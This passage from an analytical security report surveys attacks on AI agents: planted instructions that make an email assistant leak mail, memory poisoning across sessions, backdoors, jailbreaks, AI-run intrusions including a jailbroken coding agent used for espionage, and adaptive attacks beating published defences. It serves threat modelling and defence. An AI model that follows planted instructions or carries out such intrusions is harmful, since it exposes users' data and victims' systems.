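4. **Activation and action.** The assistant sends mail to someone who shouldn't have it.
5. **Persistence and propagation.** The false rule stays in the notes, or reaches a colleague's assistant in a forwarded message.
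6. **Detection, containment and recovery.** The owner notices, withdraws the assistant's permission to send, and cleans the notes.

The order isn't fixed. If the attack depends on the notes, the text has to persist before it can activate, so the fifth stage comes before the fourth. The list works better as a set of questions to ask about each attack than as a timeline.

Insertion (where the malicious content enters) and activation (when it takes effect) are the most useful pair of attributes to record. In 33 of the 284 attacks, the malicious content enters through a tool description and takes effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. In 28, it enters through outside content and takes effect immediately. In 13, it enters through a model's parameters, an add-on to the model or a template, and stays inactive until triggered.

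### Why a one-turn test misses delayed attacks

A one-turn test gives the agent poisoned content and scores what it does next. If the attack is delayed, the agent passes because it behaves normally during the test. For example, the assistant answers the supplier politely and saves a note.

According to *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), stored content can influence a later session only if the system loads it into the model's context. Some systems load certain content by default and other content only if a search or tool call fetches it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) similarly distinguishes poisoned documents that only a relevant query retrieves from poisoned long-term memory. It treats poisoned memory as the stronger form because it affects every later interaction.

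The chance of harm in a later session is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(loaded, given stored) × P(followed, given loaded)

If the assistant saves a planted rule half the time, loads a saved rule in 80% of the later sessions where it would matter, and follows a loaded rule 70% of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28% of the later sessions where the rule would matter. A test that ends with the first reply would record no successes.

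*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a test with two sessions. In the first, the agent meets a planted rule, and the researchers check whether it has entered memory. They then remove the original material and start a new session with an ordinary task. In one case, an imported note contains a rule that future expense summaries should name a different company as the recipient. After the researchers remove the note, the user asks for a routine summary, and the agent names the wrong company in an otherwise complete report.

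The benchmark has 288 cases, 192 of them with the rule hidden in outside content. The team ran each case three times on OpenClaw and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using two 2025 models with each. Once a rule from outside content was in memory, it redirected the later decision in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the pairing of agent and model. On average across the four pairings, 56% of these cases also ended with the task complete and no visible anomaly, so an alarm triggered by failed tasks or erratic behaviour would have missed most of the successful attacks.

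Those percentages leave out every case in which the rule was never stored. In the first session, the agent was also asked outright to adopt a workflow convention and given a second chance if it hadn't, so storage was easier than it would be for an instruction in a stranger's email. In a smaller experiment that counted every case, with Claude Haiku 5.5 running in Claude Code, a planted instruction on a web page entered memory in 60% of cases and affected the later ranking in 42.5%, compared with 2.5% for clean pages. In another experiment, the share of stored rules that GPT-5 followed fell from 70% to 60% after four unrelated sessions in between.

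Even a test with several sessions may not reach activation. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 model endpoints, which are specific models as their companies offered them in October 2026. The agents could save notes, search documents and send email through simulated tools. A planted document was meant to make them send a confidential file to an outsider in a later session. Seven endpoints did so in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven more in some runs. Most of Anthropic's larger models did not store the instruction.

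GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but the test rarely gave the attack a chance to take effect. The final task asked only for a draft, and these models almost never sent any email. When Leong changed the task to ask for an email to be sent, they leaked the file in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively.

*AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over long interactions, found that defences designed for one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to these longer ones.

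### Attacks on the model itself

Taxonomies of agent attacks tend to leave out attacks that work on a language model with no tools. *Agents of Chaos* requires an effect beyond an undesirable text response. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, exclude studies of jailbreaks, model extraction, membership inference and training-data poisoning unless the attack involves something specific to agents. These limits are sensible for a review, but a checklist based on it will have the same gaps. A threat model for any agent needs to cover both the attacks it inherits from its underlying model and those that its own architecture adds, which are separate branches in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that test networks for weaknesses.

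A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks work because refusal training makes a model likely to refuse the kinds of request included in training, and an unusual request may fall outside them. Jailbreaks overlap with direct prompt injection, but a jailbreak defeats safeguards against misuse, whereas a direct injection overrides the instructions of the product's developer. For example, a user who gets a shop's chatbot to write poems has injected an instruction without bypassing any safeguard against misuse.

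An attacker who poisons a model's training data may want to make the model worse in general, bias it on one subject, or install a backdoor. Truong-Le and colleagues include backdoors that affect what an agent does, and cite work showing that a backdoor in a pretrained model can survive when other developers adapt the model for new tasks.

Model extraction harms the company that owns a model by copying the model, or part of what it can do. The attacker asks it many questions and trains another model on the answers. Privacy attacks harm the people whose data was used to train the model. Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data, often by using a model's tendency to predict text it was trained on more confidently than other text. Other privacy attacks get the model to reproduce passages it has memorised.

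For the email assistant, these attacks mainly affect the provider. But if the provider trains future models on customers' mail, another customer could use a privacy attack to recover some of it. The contract at boundary D therefore has to cover training as well as storage.

### Hard cases

A poisoned tool description is the hardest case for the one-class rule. The attacker writes an instruction into a tool's description, and the model reads it while choosing a tool and follows it. Although this resembles prompt injection, Truong-Le and colleagues code it as a tool attack because they consider manipulation of the tool interface the decisive mechanism.

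It isn't clear that their own rule puts instructions in tool descriptions in the tool class. They say that instructions in web pages, emails and tool outputs can all be one mechanism, and a tool description is also text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. If the mechanism is the same, putting tool descriptions in a different class sorts them by delivery channel. A description that only exaggerates how good a tool is, so that the agent prefers it, fits the tool class better because it contains no instruction. If the 33 attacks that enter through tool descriptions are all in the tool class, moving them to prompt injection would raise that class from 57 to 90 and cut tool attacks from 70 to 37.

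A practical argument for the choice is that a designer can review tool descriptions before installing anything, but cannot review emails that have not yet arrived. However, that argument is about defences, and the classes are supposed to follow from causes.

The two coders disagreed about how to classify a backdoor that acts through a tool. One called it a tool attack because the harm appeared when the agent used a tool, and the other called it a backdoor. The resolver chose backdoor because the model was already compromised before it used the tool. This seems right, and it shows the advantage of classifying attacks by their cause rather than by where the harm appears.

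An attack that leaves a note in the assistant's memory could be classed as prompt injection or memory poisoning. It is prompt injection if a stranger's message causes a leak at once and the note is incidental, and memory poisoning if the attack cannot work without the note. The same message could be either, depending on what the attacker wants from it. Chhabra and colleagues avoid such decisions by stating that their categories are not mutually exclusive. This makes the categories easier to defend, but their totals cannot be added together.

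How often did the coders agree? On the primary class they agreed in 78.62% of the cases compared, a kappa of 0.75. Kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two figures here imply that the coders would have agreed about 14% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.75 is good for a task with eight options.

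However, this agreement figure covers only 159 attacks. One coder listed 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 different entries appeared on both lists. The coders were fairly consistent in classifying the attacks they had both identified, but much less so in deciding what counted as a separate attack, so the total of 284 depends heavily on the resolver. Agreement was also lower on most other fields, with a kappa of 0.41 for the type of safeguard and 0.37 for the component that a safeguard protects.

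### Seven layers instead of eight classes

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by the part of the system they act on. Chu objects to sorting them by type because attacks of the same type can need different defences. The survey uses seven layers: the model's parameters, its reasoning and planning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of components installed beforehand, and governance, which includes logs and oversight.

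A second axis is how long an attack takes to work. It may take effect within one model call, within one session, or across sessions. The slowest group has no session limit and contains dormant backdoors and behaviour that drifts without any discrete attack.

The layers separate some attacks that share a mechanism. Chu classifies an instruction in a tool's output under tool execution, and a malicious tool server under the ecosystem. The model reads text from both, but a designer can filter the output while the agent runs and should verify the server before installing it. The bottom layer covers jailbreaks, model extraction and backdoors, so this scheme includes attacks that *Agents of Chaos* excludes.

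Chu then presents a "nontransferability theorem", according to which a defence at one layer has no power to detect an attack localised at another. Write Xᵢ for everything that a defence at layer i can observe. The theorem says that

P(alert, given attack) = P(alert, given no attack)

on two assumptions. The defence must base its alert on Xᵢ alone, and the attack must leave the distribution of Xᵢ unchanged. The conclusion follows at once, because a detector that sees the same thing with and without an attack has nothing to react to.

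The proof is sound, but the second assumption rarely holds throughout an attack. A filter on incoming mail can't detect a planted note while it sits in the assistant's memory. When the assistant recalls the note, the text enters the model's context. When the assistant acts on it, a recipient and a message appear at the sending tool, where the owner can refuse them. Any attack that does harm through a tool changes what a defence at that tool can observe. Chu acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover attacks that cross layers, and says elsewhere that dangerous attacks often do.

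It is useful to check whether a defence examines the input that carries the attack. In Leong's experiments on defences, filters on the user's request did not examine the planted instruction, because it arrived through a document search. Removing the tool for recalling memories stopped the attack in eight of nine models. But in a further test, three models found the instruction again in the document store without any help from the attacker, and the attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of their runs.

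Chu placed 116 papers in the 28 combinations of layer and time. Some papers cover several combinations, so this made 144 placements, of which only nine (6.3%) fell in the top three layers and the two slowest groups. One person made all the placements. The share stayed below 9% when Chu randomly dropped papers or altered placements, but these checks cannot detect a consistent bias in that person's judgement. Chu also reports that none of the surveyed benchmarks tests the two slowest groups. This was not true of the whole field, because *AgentLAB*, published two months earlier, includes a memory-poisoning test that separates planting the poisoned memory from its later use.

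### Known threats and tested ones

A threat can appear in every catalogue without anyone having tried it on a working agent. Baek and colleagues distinguish listed threats from tested ones by describing each threat in four parts, written T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩. S is the part of the system affected, B the trust boundary involved, P the security property violated, and A the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested the threat. For the supplier's message, S would be the assistant's reasoning and its sending tool, B the boundary between the agent and its environment, P confidentiality, and A a single agent. The last part is unusual because it describes the evidence. If it is blank, the reviewed studies had not tested the threat, but the threat might still work.

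One review derived 32 families of threat from 66 studies published between 2022 and 2026. It then examined 22 red-team studies that had carried out an attack and published some material that others can inspect, such as code or test cases. Sixteen of these tested a single agent and six tested several agents together. Only seven tested a defence. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, jailbreaks, memory poisoning or attacks through tools. The studies gave less coverage to failures of human oversight and to compromise that persists between sessions.

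The review also covers 11 benchmarks, ten of them for single agents. They add little independent evidence, because ten of the 11 belong to studies already among the 22. The requirement for public material excludes work by companies that keep their tests private, so the gaps are, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge, gaps in this selection of studies.

Studies that test attacks have used "attack success" for three different outcomes, which the review distinguishes. In model compromise, the attack changes the model's response. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's plan or chosen action. In system impact, something outside the agent has verifiably changed. For example, an attack that makes an assistant call its email-sending tool has compromised the agent, but it has system impact only if the message verifiably leaves the mailbox.

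There is even less evidence on defences. Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards and 660 cases in which a source explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack. In 382 of these cases (58%), nobody in the reviewed sources had evaluated the safeguard against that attack. Of the other 278, the coders rated the protection strong in 32 (about 5% of all 660), partial in 107 and limited in 139.

Some of the untested safeguards may work very well. The grades are also a matter of judgement, and the reported agreement figures don't cover them. The uneven spread of safeguards across the stages of an attack is a more robust finding. Of the safeguards, 247 are meant for prevention, 141 for detection, 14 for repairing a compromised system and two for recovery after an incident. An owner who discovers a planted note will find plenty of advice on keeping such notes out, but very little on how to work out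 which of the last three months' replies it affected.

None of these counts measures real-world frequency. Prompt injection makes up 20% of the attacks in *Agents of Chaos*, but that isn't its share of all attacks on agents or an agent's chance of encountering one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page per 100,000 addresses. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the instructions, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

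Measuring the web avoids the bias of counting papers, but it doesn't give a probability of harm either. The measurement leaves out private email, where an attacker can choose the victim, and it counts planted instructions whether or not any agent obeyed them. An agent that reads thousands of pages a day will also encounter them far more often than one that reads ten.

### What a threat model should cover at minimum

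A threat model should go through all eight classes and the attacks on the model itself, and give a reason for each one it excludes. Neither the number of papers nor the lack of a published test is a valid reason. For each remaining class, it should state where the attack enters the system and what event makes it take effect. The table does this for the email assistant.

| Attack | Where it could enter | When it takes effect |
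|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A message from anyone | When the model reads the message |
| Tool attack | A changed description of the fetching or sending tool | When the model chooses or calls the tool |
| Memory poisoning | A stranger's text saved in the notes | In any later session that loads the notes |
| Multi-agent attack | Mail written by a correspondent's own assistant | When either assistant acts on the other's text |
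| Backdoor | The provider's model or a template in the scaffold | When the trigger appears, possibly never |
| Computer-use or coding-agent attack | Set aside: the assistant runs no code and has no browser | Review if it gains either |
| Supply-chain attack | An update to the scaffold or an add-on | At installation or a later run |
| Goal or planning manipulation | Several messages that together change the task | Over several passes through the loop |
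| Jailbreak | The owner's own request | When the model answers |
| Training-data poisoning | The provider's training data | Whenever the model meets the affected subject or trigger |
| Model extraction or privacy attack | Questions put to the provider's model | When the attacker has collected enough answers |

The designer also needs to record which of the three levels of success each test measures, and whether anyone has tested each safeguard against the attack it is meant to stop. Harm without an adversary keeps its own row because none of these classes includes it.

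The table shows a gap in the assistant's existing check, which looks for phrases that leak from one conversation to another but doesn't require the session to end in between. To test the rule that only the owner's words go into the notes, the designer has to send a marked message, close the session, open a new one and give the assistant an ordinary task that involves sending mail. If the task requires only a draft, the test could repeat the mistake in Leong's first version.

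## AI-assisted malware and how much of the work the AI does

Attackers also use language models as tools, often against networks that contain no AI. Security companies and journalists apply the term "AI malware" to intrusions run entirely by a model, malware that includes a few lines of model-written code, and fake installers that only use a model's name. Defenders need different measures for each, so "AI malware" is too broad an entry for a threat model.

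### Four things people call AI malware

In the simplest case, a model helps somebody write the malware. Several research teams have concluded that the developer of FunkSec, which locks a victim's files and demands a ransom, generated part of its code with a model. The finished program is ordinary software. Defenders can expect more versions from more people, so lists of known bad files will go out of date sooner. But FunkSec still has to disable security software and delete backups, and a monitoring program can react to those actions whether a person or a model wrote the code.

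Other malware calls a model while running. In November 2025 Google reported the first such families it had found, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. PROMPTFLUX prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's own code, and PROMPTSTEAL, which steals information, gets its commands from a model hosted on Hugging Face. In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, which prompts Gemini for code that downloads more malware. PROMPTSPY, which Google analysed in May, uses a model to interpret the state of the victim's machine and generate suitable commands.

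Someone who inspects such a file beforehand won't find the commands, because the model hasn't written them yet. But the malware has to contact a model service, and a defender can look for that traffic and block it. *AI Malware*, a survey of cases up to late 2025 by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, found no confirmed malware that carried its own model and so didn't need this connection. Blocking one service may not be enough. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), a tool called CLOSEDQUORUM, built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, queries models from four companies and keeps going if one is unavailable.

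When an agent runs the intrusion, it can use standard tools, so there may be no unusual file to find. The defender has less time and has to recognise the behaviour itself, such as an account logging in to machines it has never used before. The weaknesses are mostly familiar, so fixing known flaws and limiting what each account can reach still helps.

Some "AI malware" contains no AI. For example, criminals put "ChatGPT" in the filename of a cryptocurrency miner because people are looking for AI programs to install. Only the disguise is new, and ordinary controls on what staff may install deal with it.

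A campaign can also combine AI-written malware with an AI agent that deploys it. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes a spying operation that used custom malware and stole credentials. The term "AI-powered" would fit if a model wrote that malware, if an agent deployed it, or both.

### A scale with five levels

Recorded Future proposes a scale, called AIM3, for rating how mature a use of AI is. The company itself rated the examples in the table.

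| Level | What attackers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimenting | Build prototypes and demonstrations | PROMPTFLUX |
| 2. Adopting | Use AI for familiar work, such as phishing emails, research on targets and coding | OSSTUN, a tool for controlling infected machines that a state-sponsored group developed with Gemini |
| 3. Optimizing | Call a model during the attack to generate commands or adapt code | PROMPTSTEAL |
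| 4. Transforming | Use frameworks built around AI that plan several steps and use tools, with a human involved | The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 |
| 5. Scaling | Have agents run whole campaigns with no human oversight | None verified |

PROMPTFLUX fits both level 1 and level 3. It calls a model to adapt its code as it runs, which matches the definition of level 3 almost word for word. Recorded Future puts it at level 1 because Google had labelled it experimental. If its author sent the same file to many victims, the rating would have to rise to level 3, even though the software had not changed.

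The scale is hard to apply because it measures several things at once. Levels 1 and 2 depend largely on how serious the user is, level 3 on where the model sits in the attack, and levels 4 and 5 on how much a human still decides. These often go together, but they don't have to. Villager, a Chinese framework for testing network security, is rated level 3 even though Recorded Future calls it "AI-native", the term that defines level 4. CLOSEDQUORUM, which became known later, is even harder to place. It has no built-in way for a person to give it commands once it is running, which suggests level 5, but its discoverers could not establish whether anyone has used it on a real target, which suggests level 1.

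A threat model would do better to record three things separately: whether the AI model is used to develop the malware, runs inside it or operates the attack; which decisions a person still makes; and the best evidence of real use. ATLAS's grades of "feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized" already cover the third. The scale is still useful for checking headlines. Recorded Future counts four announcements of a "first-ever" kind of AI malware or AI attack between July and November 2025. One was about PromptLock, ransomware that turned out to be a demonstration for an academic paper.

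### Counting files

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is the most careful attempt to find out how much of this malware reaches real victims. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 files from its own analysis service, published research and VirusTotal, where anyone can upload suspicious files. The team included any file connected to AI, even if only by name. It then searched for those files in its telemetry, the records that the company's products send back from customers' computers and networks.

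Twelve of the 405 files (3%) had appeared on customers' computers, and roughly 15 to 20 had appeared in the network records. The products raised an alert for all twelve. Most of the other files were researchers' demonstrations, uploads from organisations testing their own defences, or ordinary malware with AI branding. Many of the demonstrations could not have hurt anyone. Some could attack only the machine they ran on or a private network, and some demanded ransom payments to an address from which nobody can collect them.

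Eight of the twelve are versions of FunkSec. (Unit 42 gives the number as seven in its text but lists eight, and only eight brings the total to twelve.) Another arrived alongside AI-branded lures, with no reported AI in the file itself. The most widespread was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, so a single file can account for most of the exposure. Unit 42 does not describe any of the twelve as calling a model while running.

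The study came out in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, just before the first public cases of malware that calls a model. Ukraine's computer emergency team linked PROMPTSTEAL to a phishing campaign in July 2025, and Google described PROMPTFLUX that November. If any of the 405 files date from after June 2025, they could not have appeared in those records, however widely they spread.

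Unit 42 also identified files by their hash, a fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. If AI makes it easy to produce new versions, a search for 405 exact fingerprints will miss many modified versions of those files. The collection contains only files that somebody had already noticed, and the telemetry covers only organisations that buy this company's protection. Twelve is therefore a minimum. The 3% depends partly on how many demonstrations researchers upload, so it doesn't measure the rate of anything that happens to victims. If researchers uploaded enough demonstrations to double the collection, the figure would fall to 1.5% even if attackers changed nothing.

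Arctic Wolf, another security company, gives a very different picture. Between February 2025 and February 2026, its researchers found 22,331 files in several malware repositories that matched their rules for signs of AI use. When they collected the files, 39% had not been flagged by any signature-based antivirus program, the kind that looks for known patterns. Arctic Wolf thinks this suggests that much of the malware is structurally new. Some of it may be, but a harmless or broken script would also go unflagged, and some of the files could never have worked because they relied on software components that don't exist. The researchers linked only 1.4% of the files, about 310, to known groups or targeted attacks. When they ran samples in a laboratory, they could still detect the malware by its behaviour, as Unit 42 also found.

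Arctic Wolf's total shows that many people are making such files, whereas Unit 42 measured how many had arrived somewhere. Counts of AI-enabled malware also vary widely. About 8% of Arctic Wolf's files, nearly 1,800, contained code for calling a model at runtime. According to TechSpot, Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco's Talos threat intelligence group, found only about nine named families of AI-enabled malware in public reports, and then about 20 more examples with a tool built for the search. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since Arctic Wolf's figure includes files that call a model only to get a name or a message.

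All such counts also depend on recognising code that a model wrote. Interviewed in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security lists the usual signs: a tidy comment on every function, log messages in a uniform style and good English, and emoji. Many programs are compiled into machine instructions, which discards the comments. A careful author can delete the other signs, and some people write tidy code themselves. Arctic Wolf's rules looked for much the same features, so they are best at catching people who paste a model's output into a script without editing it. Every count of this kind probably under-represents skilled attackers.

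### Reading attackers' prompts

Cisco Talos had better evidence of what the models did. Coding assistants log the user's prompts, and some attackers had accidentally exposed their logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). In most of the cases, Talos could read both the attacker's requests and the model's replies.

The attackers' own skill made a large difference. One operator, who showed little or no understanding of programming in the logs, had a model write a tool for flooding websites with traffic from hijacked Android televisions. The operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The tool worked to some extent, but the operator had to persuade the model again for every repair, and it increasingly refused. A French-speaking operator of moderate ability did better, using AI to turn public research on a known flaw into a system that scanned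 websites and collected credentials from them. The system's target list held 9,180 hosts, and its output came from 54 of them.

Talos found skilled attackers using a framework called Hephaestus, in which more than a dozen specialised agents took an intrusion from researching the victim to gaining lasting access, with no human action in between. The attackers broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. A Spanish-speaking attacker built a permanent agent on OpenClaw and switched to a model without safeguards when a commercial model refused to help. The agent then copied an application's database containing records of more than 1,300 users.

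The logs also record failures, which published incident reports seldom include. One operator's assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Another carried out more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions and found a way to view private camera recordings, but failed to take over the server behind them.

Talos learned only about attackers careless enough to leave their logs exposed. It calls the material "a significant corpus" and presents selected cases, which cannot show how common any of this is. Axios reports that the attackers mostly used closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. That partly reflects where the logs came from, since Talos names Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini as sources. Some people in the logs may have been legitimate security testers.

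Even with logs, it isn't always possible to tell what the AI contributed. One Turkish-speaking operator had as many as 582 hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency at once. AI assistants were in use across the operator's servers, but no recovered conversation connects the assistants to the mining software.

### Intrusions run by agents

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted what it believed was the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. According to Recorded Future, Anthropic attributed the campaign to Chinese state actors who had jailbroken its coding agent, Claude Code, and used it throughout an intrusion. Critics objected that people had still done about 10% of the work, at some of the decision points.

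That 10% is hard to interpret. If it is the people's share of all the steps, the AI did most of the labour, but the people may have made the decisions the campaign depended on, such as which targets to attack and what to steal. The interpretation matters less to the victim's defenders, who face nine tenths of the activity at machine speed either way. Anthropic also had an unusual view of the campaign, because a model's provider can read the requests that pass through its own service and the victim cannot. But the provider has no such record of work done by other models or by hand.

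Several later cases came from companies that investigate break-ins. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransom attack on a company. The attacker got in through a public interface, then had agents map the network, go through the source code and seize administrators' credentials. The agents also obtained master keys to the company's cloud AI systems and left the victim an 80-page report on its security. The attack used more than 50 of the techniques in ATT&CK but required no previously unknown flaw. It took under ten hours, while Cruz and colleagues would have expected human teams to need about two weeks. That is more than 30 times faster if they meant elapsed time, or about eight times faster if they meant ten eight-hour working days.

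Part of this account comes from the attacker, who described the methods during ransom negotiations and had reason to sound formidable. But the investigators also found independent signs of AI use, including parallel calls to several models and structured notes that agents passed to each other.

Google's reports support the same conclusion. Its September 2026 report, as summarised by CyberInsider, describes a criminal who used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. On 12 November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described break-ins carried out with Cairn, an open-source agent framework (unrelated to Fetterman's search tool, CAIRN). Four days later, Google's threat intelligence group reported in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attackers are increasingly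 moving from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. The fully automated attack by Russian-speaking hackers, which Otto reported the same day, used a system that Google calls exploit_agent. If Google is right about that attack, it meets or nearly meets Recorded Future's level 5. It may fall short because it was a single automated attack rather than a campaign run at scale.

Google draws on break-ins that its Mandiant consultants investigate, its tracking of known groups, and abuse of its own platforms. These sources are broader than one product's telemetry, but they cover an attacker who runs an open model on private machines only if a victim or a mistake exposes the attack. Investigators have also begun to look for signs of agents, which would raise the number of reported cases even if attackers' behaviour had not changed. I doubt this explains the whole increase, because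 the cases come from different investigators and describe behaviour, such as agents passing notes to each other, that would have been hard to overlook earlier.

All these companies have something to sell. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the November findings and promotes Google's AI defence product on the same page. Unit 42's reassuring malware study likewise recommends the products that caught the twelve files. A security company gains both from a frightening threat and from evidence that its product stops it, so its commercial interest can favour either alarming or reassuring claims. That interest is a good reason to give more weight to the details of a case than to the general claims around it.

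### Faster development or more success?

SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* took its headline from the Unit 42 study. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Models let people write and revise malware faster.
2. However it came about, malware has to act on the victim's computer, and defenders detect it by what it does there.
3. What limits attackers is getting past defences, and a model that writes code does little to help with that.
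4. So AI speeds up development much more than it raises the share of attacks that succeed.

The claim about speed is well supported by the Talos logs, which show people with limited programming skill obtaining working tools. Unit 42 stresses much weaker evidence, which is that several FunkSec versions were built within six days, a pace it says suggests AI. A programmer can make a small change and rebuild a program several times in an afternoon, so the dates alone prove little.

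The claim about detection also holds for malware that a model helped write because, as Unit 42 wrote in an earlier article, the techniques for breaking into a computer depend on that computer's technology, whatever the attacker is using. The claim is weaker for intrusions that an AI agent carries out, because the defender may have no malicious file to examine, only a series of permitted actions with standard tools.

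The argument then depends on its claim about what limits attackers, and the autumn's cases count against that claim. The agents in the ransom attack did the supposedly difficult part by finding their way through the network, taking over privileged accounts and changing their plans when something failed. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* had already announced the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet) that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Google thinks it may have stopped the attacker before they could use the exploit on a mass scale as planned.

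Unit 42 seems to have held both views within a week. Two days after the malware study, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported the team's warning that AI now favoured attackers over defenders. The two statements are compatible if the study is about files and the warning is about agents, but a reader who saw only the headline figure of 12 in 405 would have misunderstood the second half of 2026.

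Against a slow defender, a faster attacker succeeds more often, even if it is no better at hiding. A security team that takes a day to investigate an alert can still stop a two-week intrusion, but not one that ends after ten hours. Automated attacks leave conspicuous traces, but these help the defender only if someone acts on them in time.

Even if the success rate stayed exactly the same, the number of victims would not:

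victims = attempts × success rate

The French-speaking operator obtained data from 54 of 9,180 hosts, or 0.6%. At that rate, there would be 540 victims among ten times as many similar hosts. Anyone responsible for a single well-defended company may reasonably care most about the rate, but a government or an insurer has to care about the total number of victims.

The argument is sound for malware written with AI and aimed at well-protected computers, at least up to mid-2025. It doesn't apply to intrusions that agents carry out. Nobody has shown that agents succeed more often than human intruders, because nearly all published cases are successes and failed attempts go uncounted. But agents have succeeded against real organisations, so a threat model has to allow for such intrusions now.

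### What to assume about open-weight models

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot watch how people use it, ban an account or withdraw it. Refusal training stays in the downloaded copy, but someone with access to the parameters can often remove it easily.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. It found the closed model whose results a new open model matched, then compared their release dates. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On long simulated intrusions, the gap was just under seven months. AISI had previously found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between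 January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

AISI warns that the gap between open and closed models may change. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had measured, and AISI does not predict when open models will match them. If the delay were again four to seven months, open models would have caught up between August and November 2026. A threat model written in December should assume that attackers either have that level of ability without safeguards or will have it soon.

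For a system that will be in use for a year or more, I would go further and assume the ability of today's best public closed model, because the system will probably still be running when an open model catches up. The assumption may be too pessimistic for a few months, but that is a minor problem compared with redesigning a system already in use.

Safeguards on closed models don't justify a weaker assumption in the meantime either. Talos found that safeguards stopped few of the attackers whose logs it read, and Axios reports that some attackers appeared to be using companies' stolen AI accounts. Safeguards slow attackers down, and the Android television case shows that they can frustrate a beginner. Defenders can count that as a benefit but should not depend on it, because they don't control which model an attacker uses.

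For the email assistant, this means the row on access should also list a capable model with no safeguards. The stranger, who can already rehearse on another copy of the product, can use that model to write a thousand versions of a message and revise each one according to how the copy responds.

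## Attackers who adapt, and what an attack success rate means

In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising a message according to how a copy of the assistant responds. A fixed attack is text written beforehand that stays the same however the system responds. Researchers have mostly tested defences against lists of fixed attacks, because a list is easy to run and lets them compare two systems on identical inputs.

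Testing a defence on published attacks usually makes it look stronger than it is. Suppose a developer tests a new filter for the email assistant on 500 published injections, and it blocks them all. The people who wrote those injections were attacking older systems and had never seen this filter. The developer had probably seen the injections, or similar ones, and may have trained the filter on them. A real attacker tries injections against the finished filter and keeps the ones that get through.

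Write s(a) for the chance that an attack a succeeds. The test and the attacker then produce different quantities:

result on the list = average of s(a) over the 500 attacks

result for an adaptive attacker = highest s(a) among all the attacks the attacker can find

The first can be zero while the second is close to 1. A longer list narrows the gap only if it happens to include something similar to what the attacker will find.

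### Twelve defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two of the defences rely on how the prompt is laid out, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four filters, three let through over 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Another defence runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know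 about. Attacks built without knowledge of the check succeeded 76% of the time, and those built with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy gave only a little protection.

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a chosen subset of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants, taken together, succeeded in 100%. At least one person therefore succeeded in each case, but this doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the automated search.

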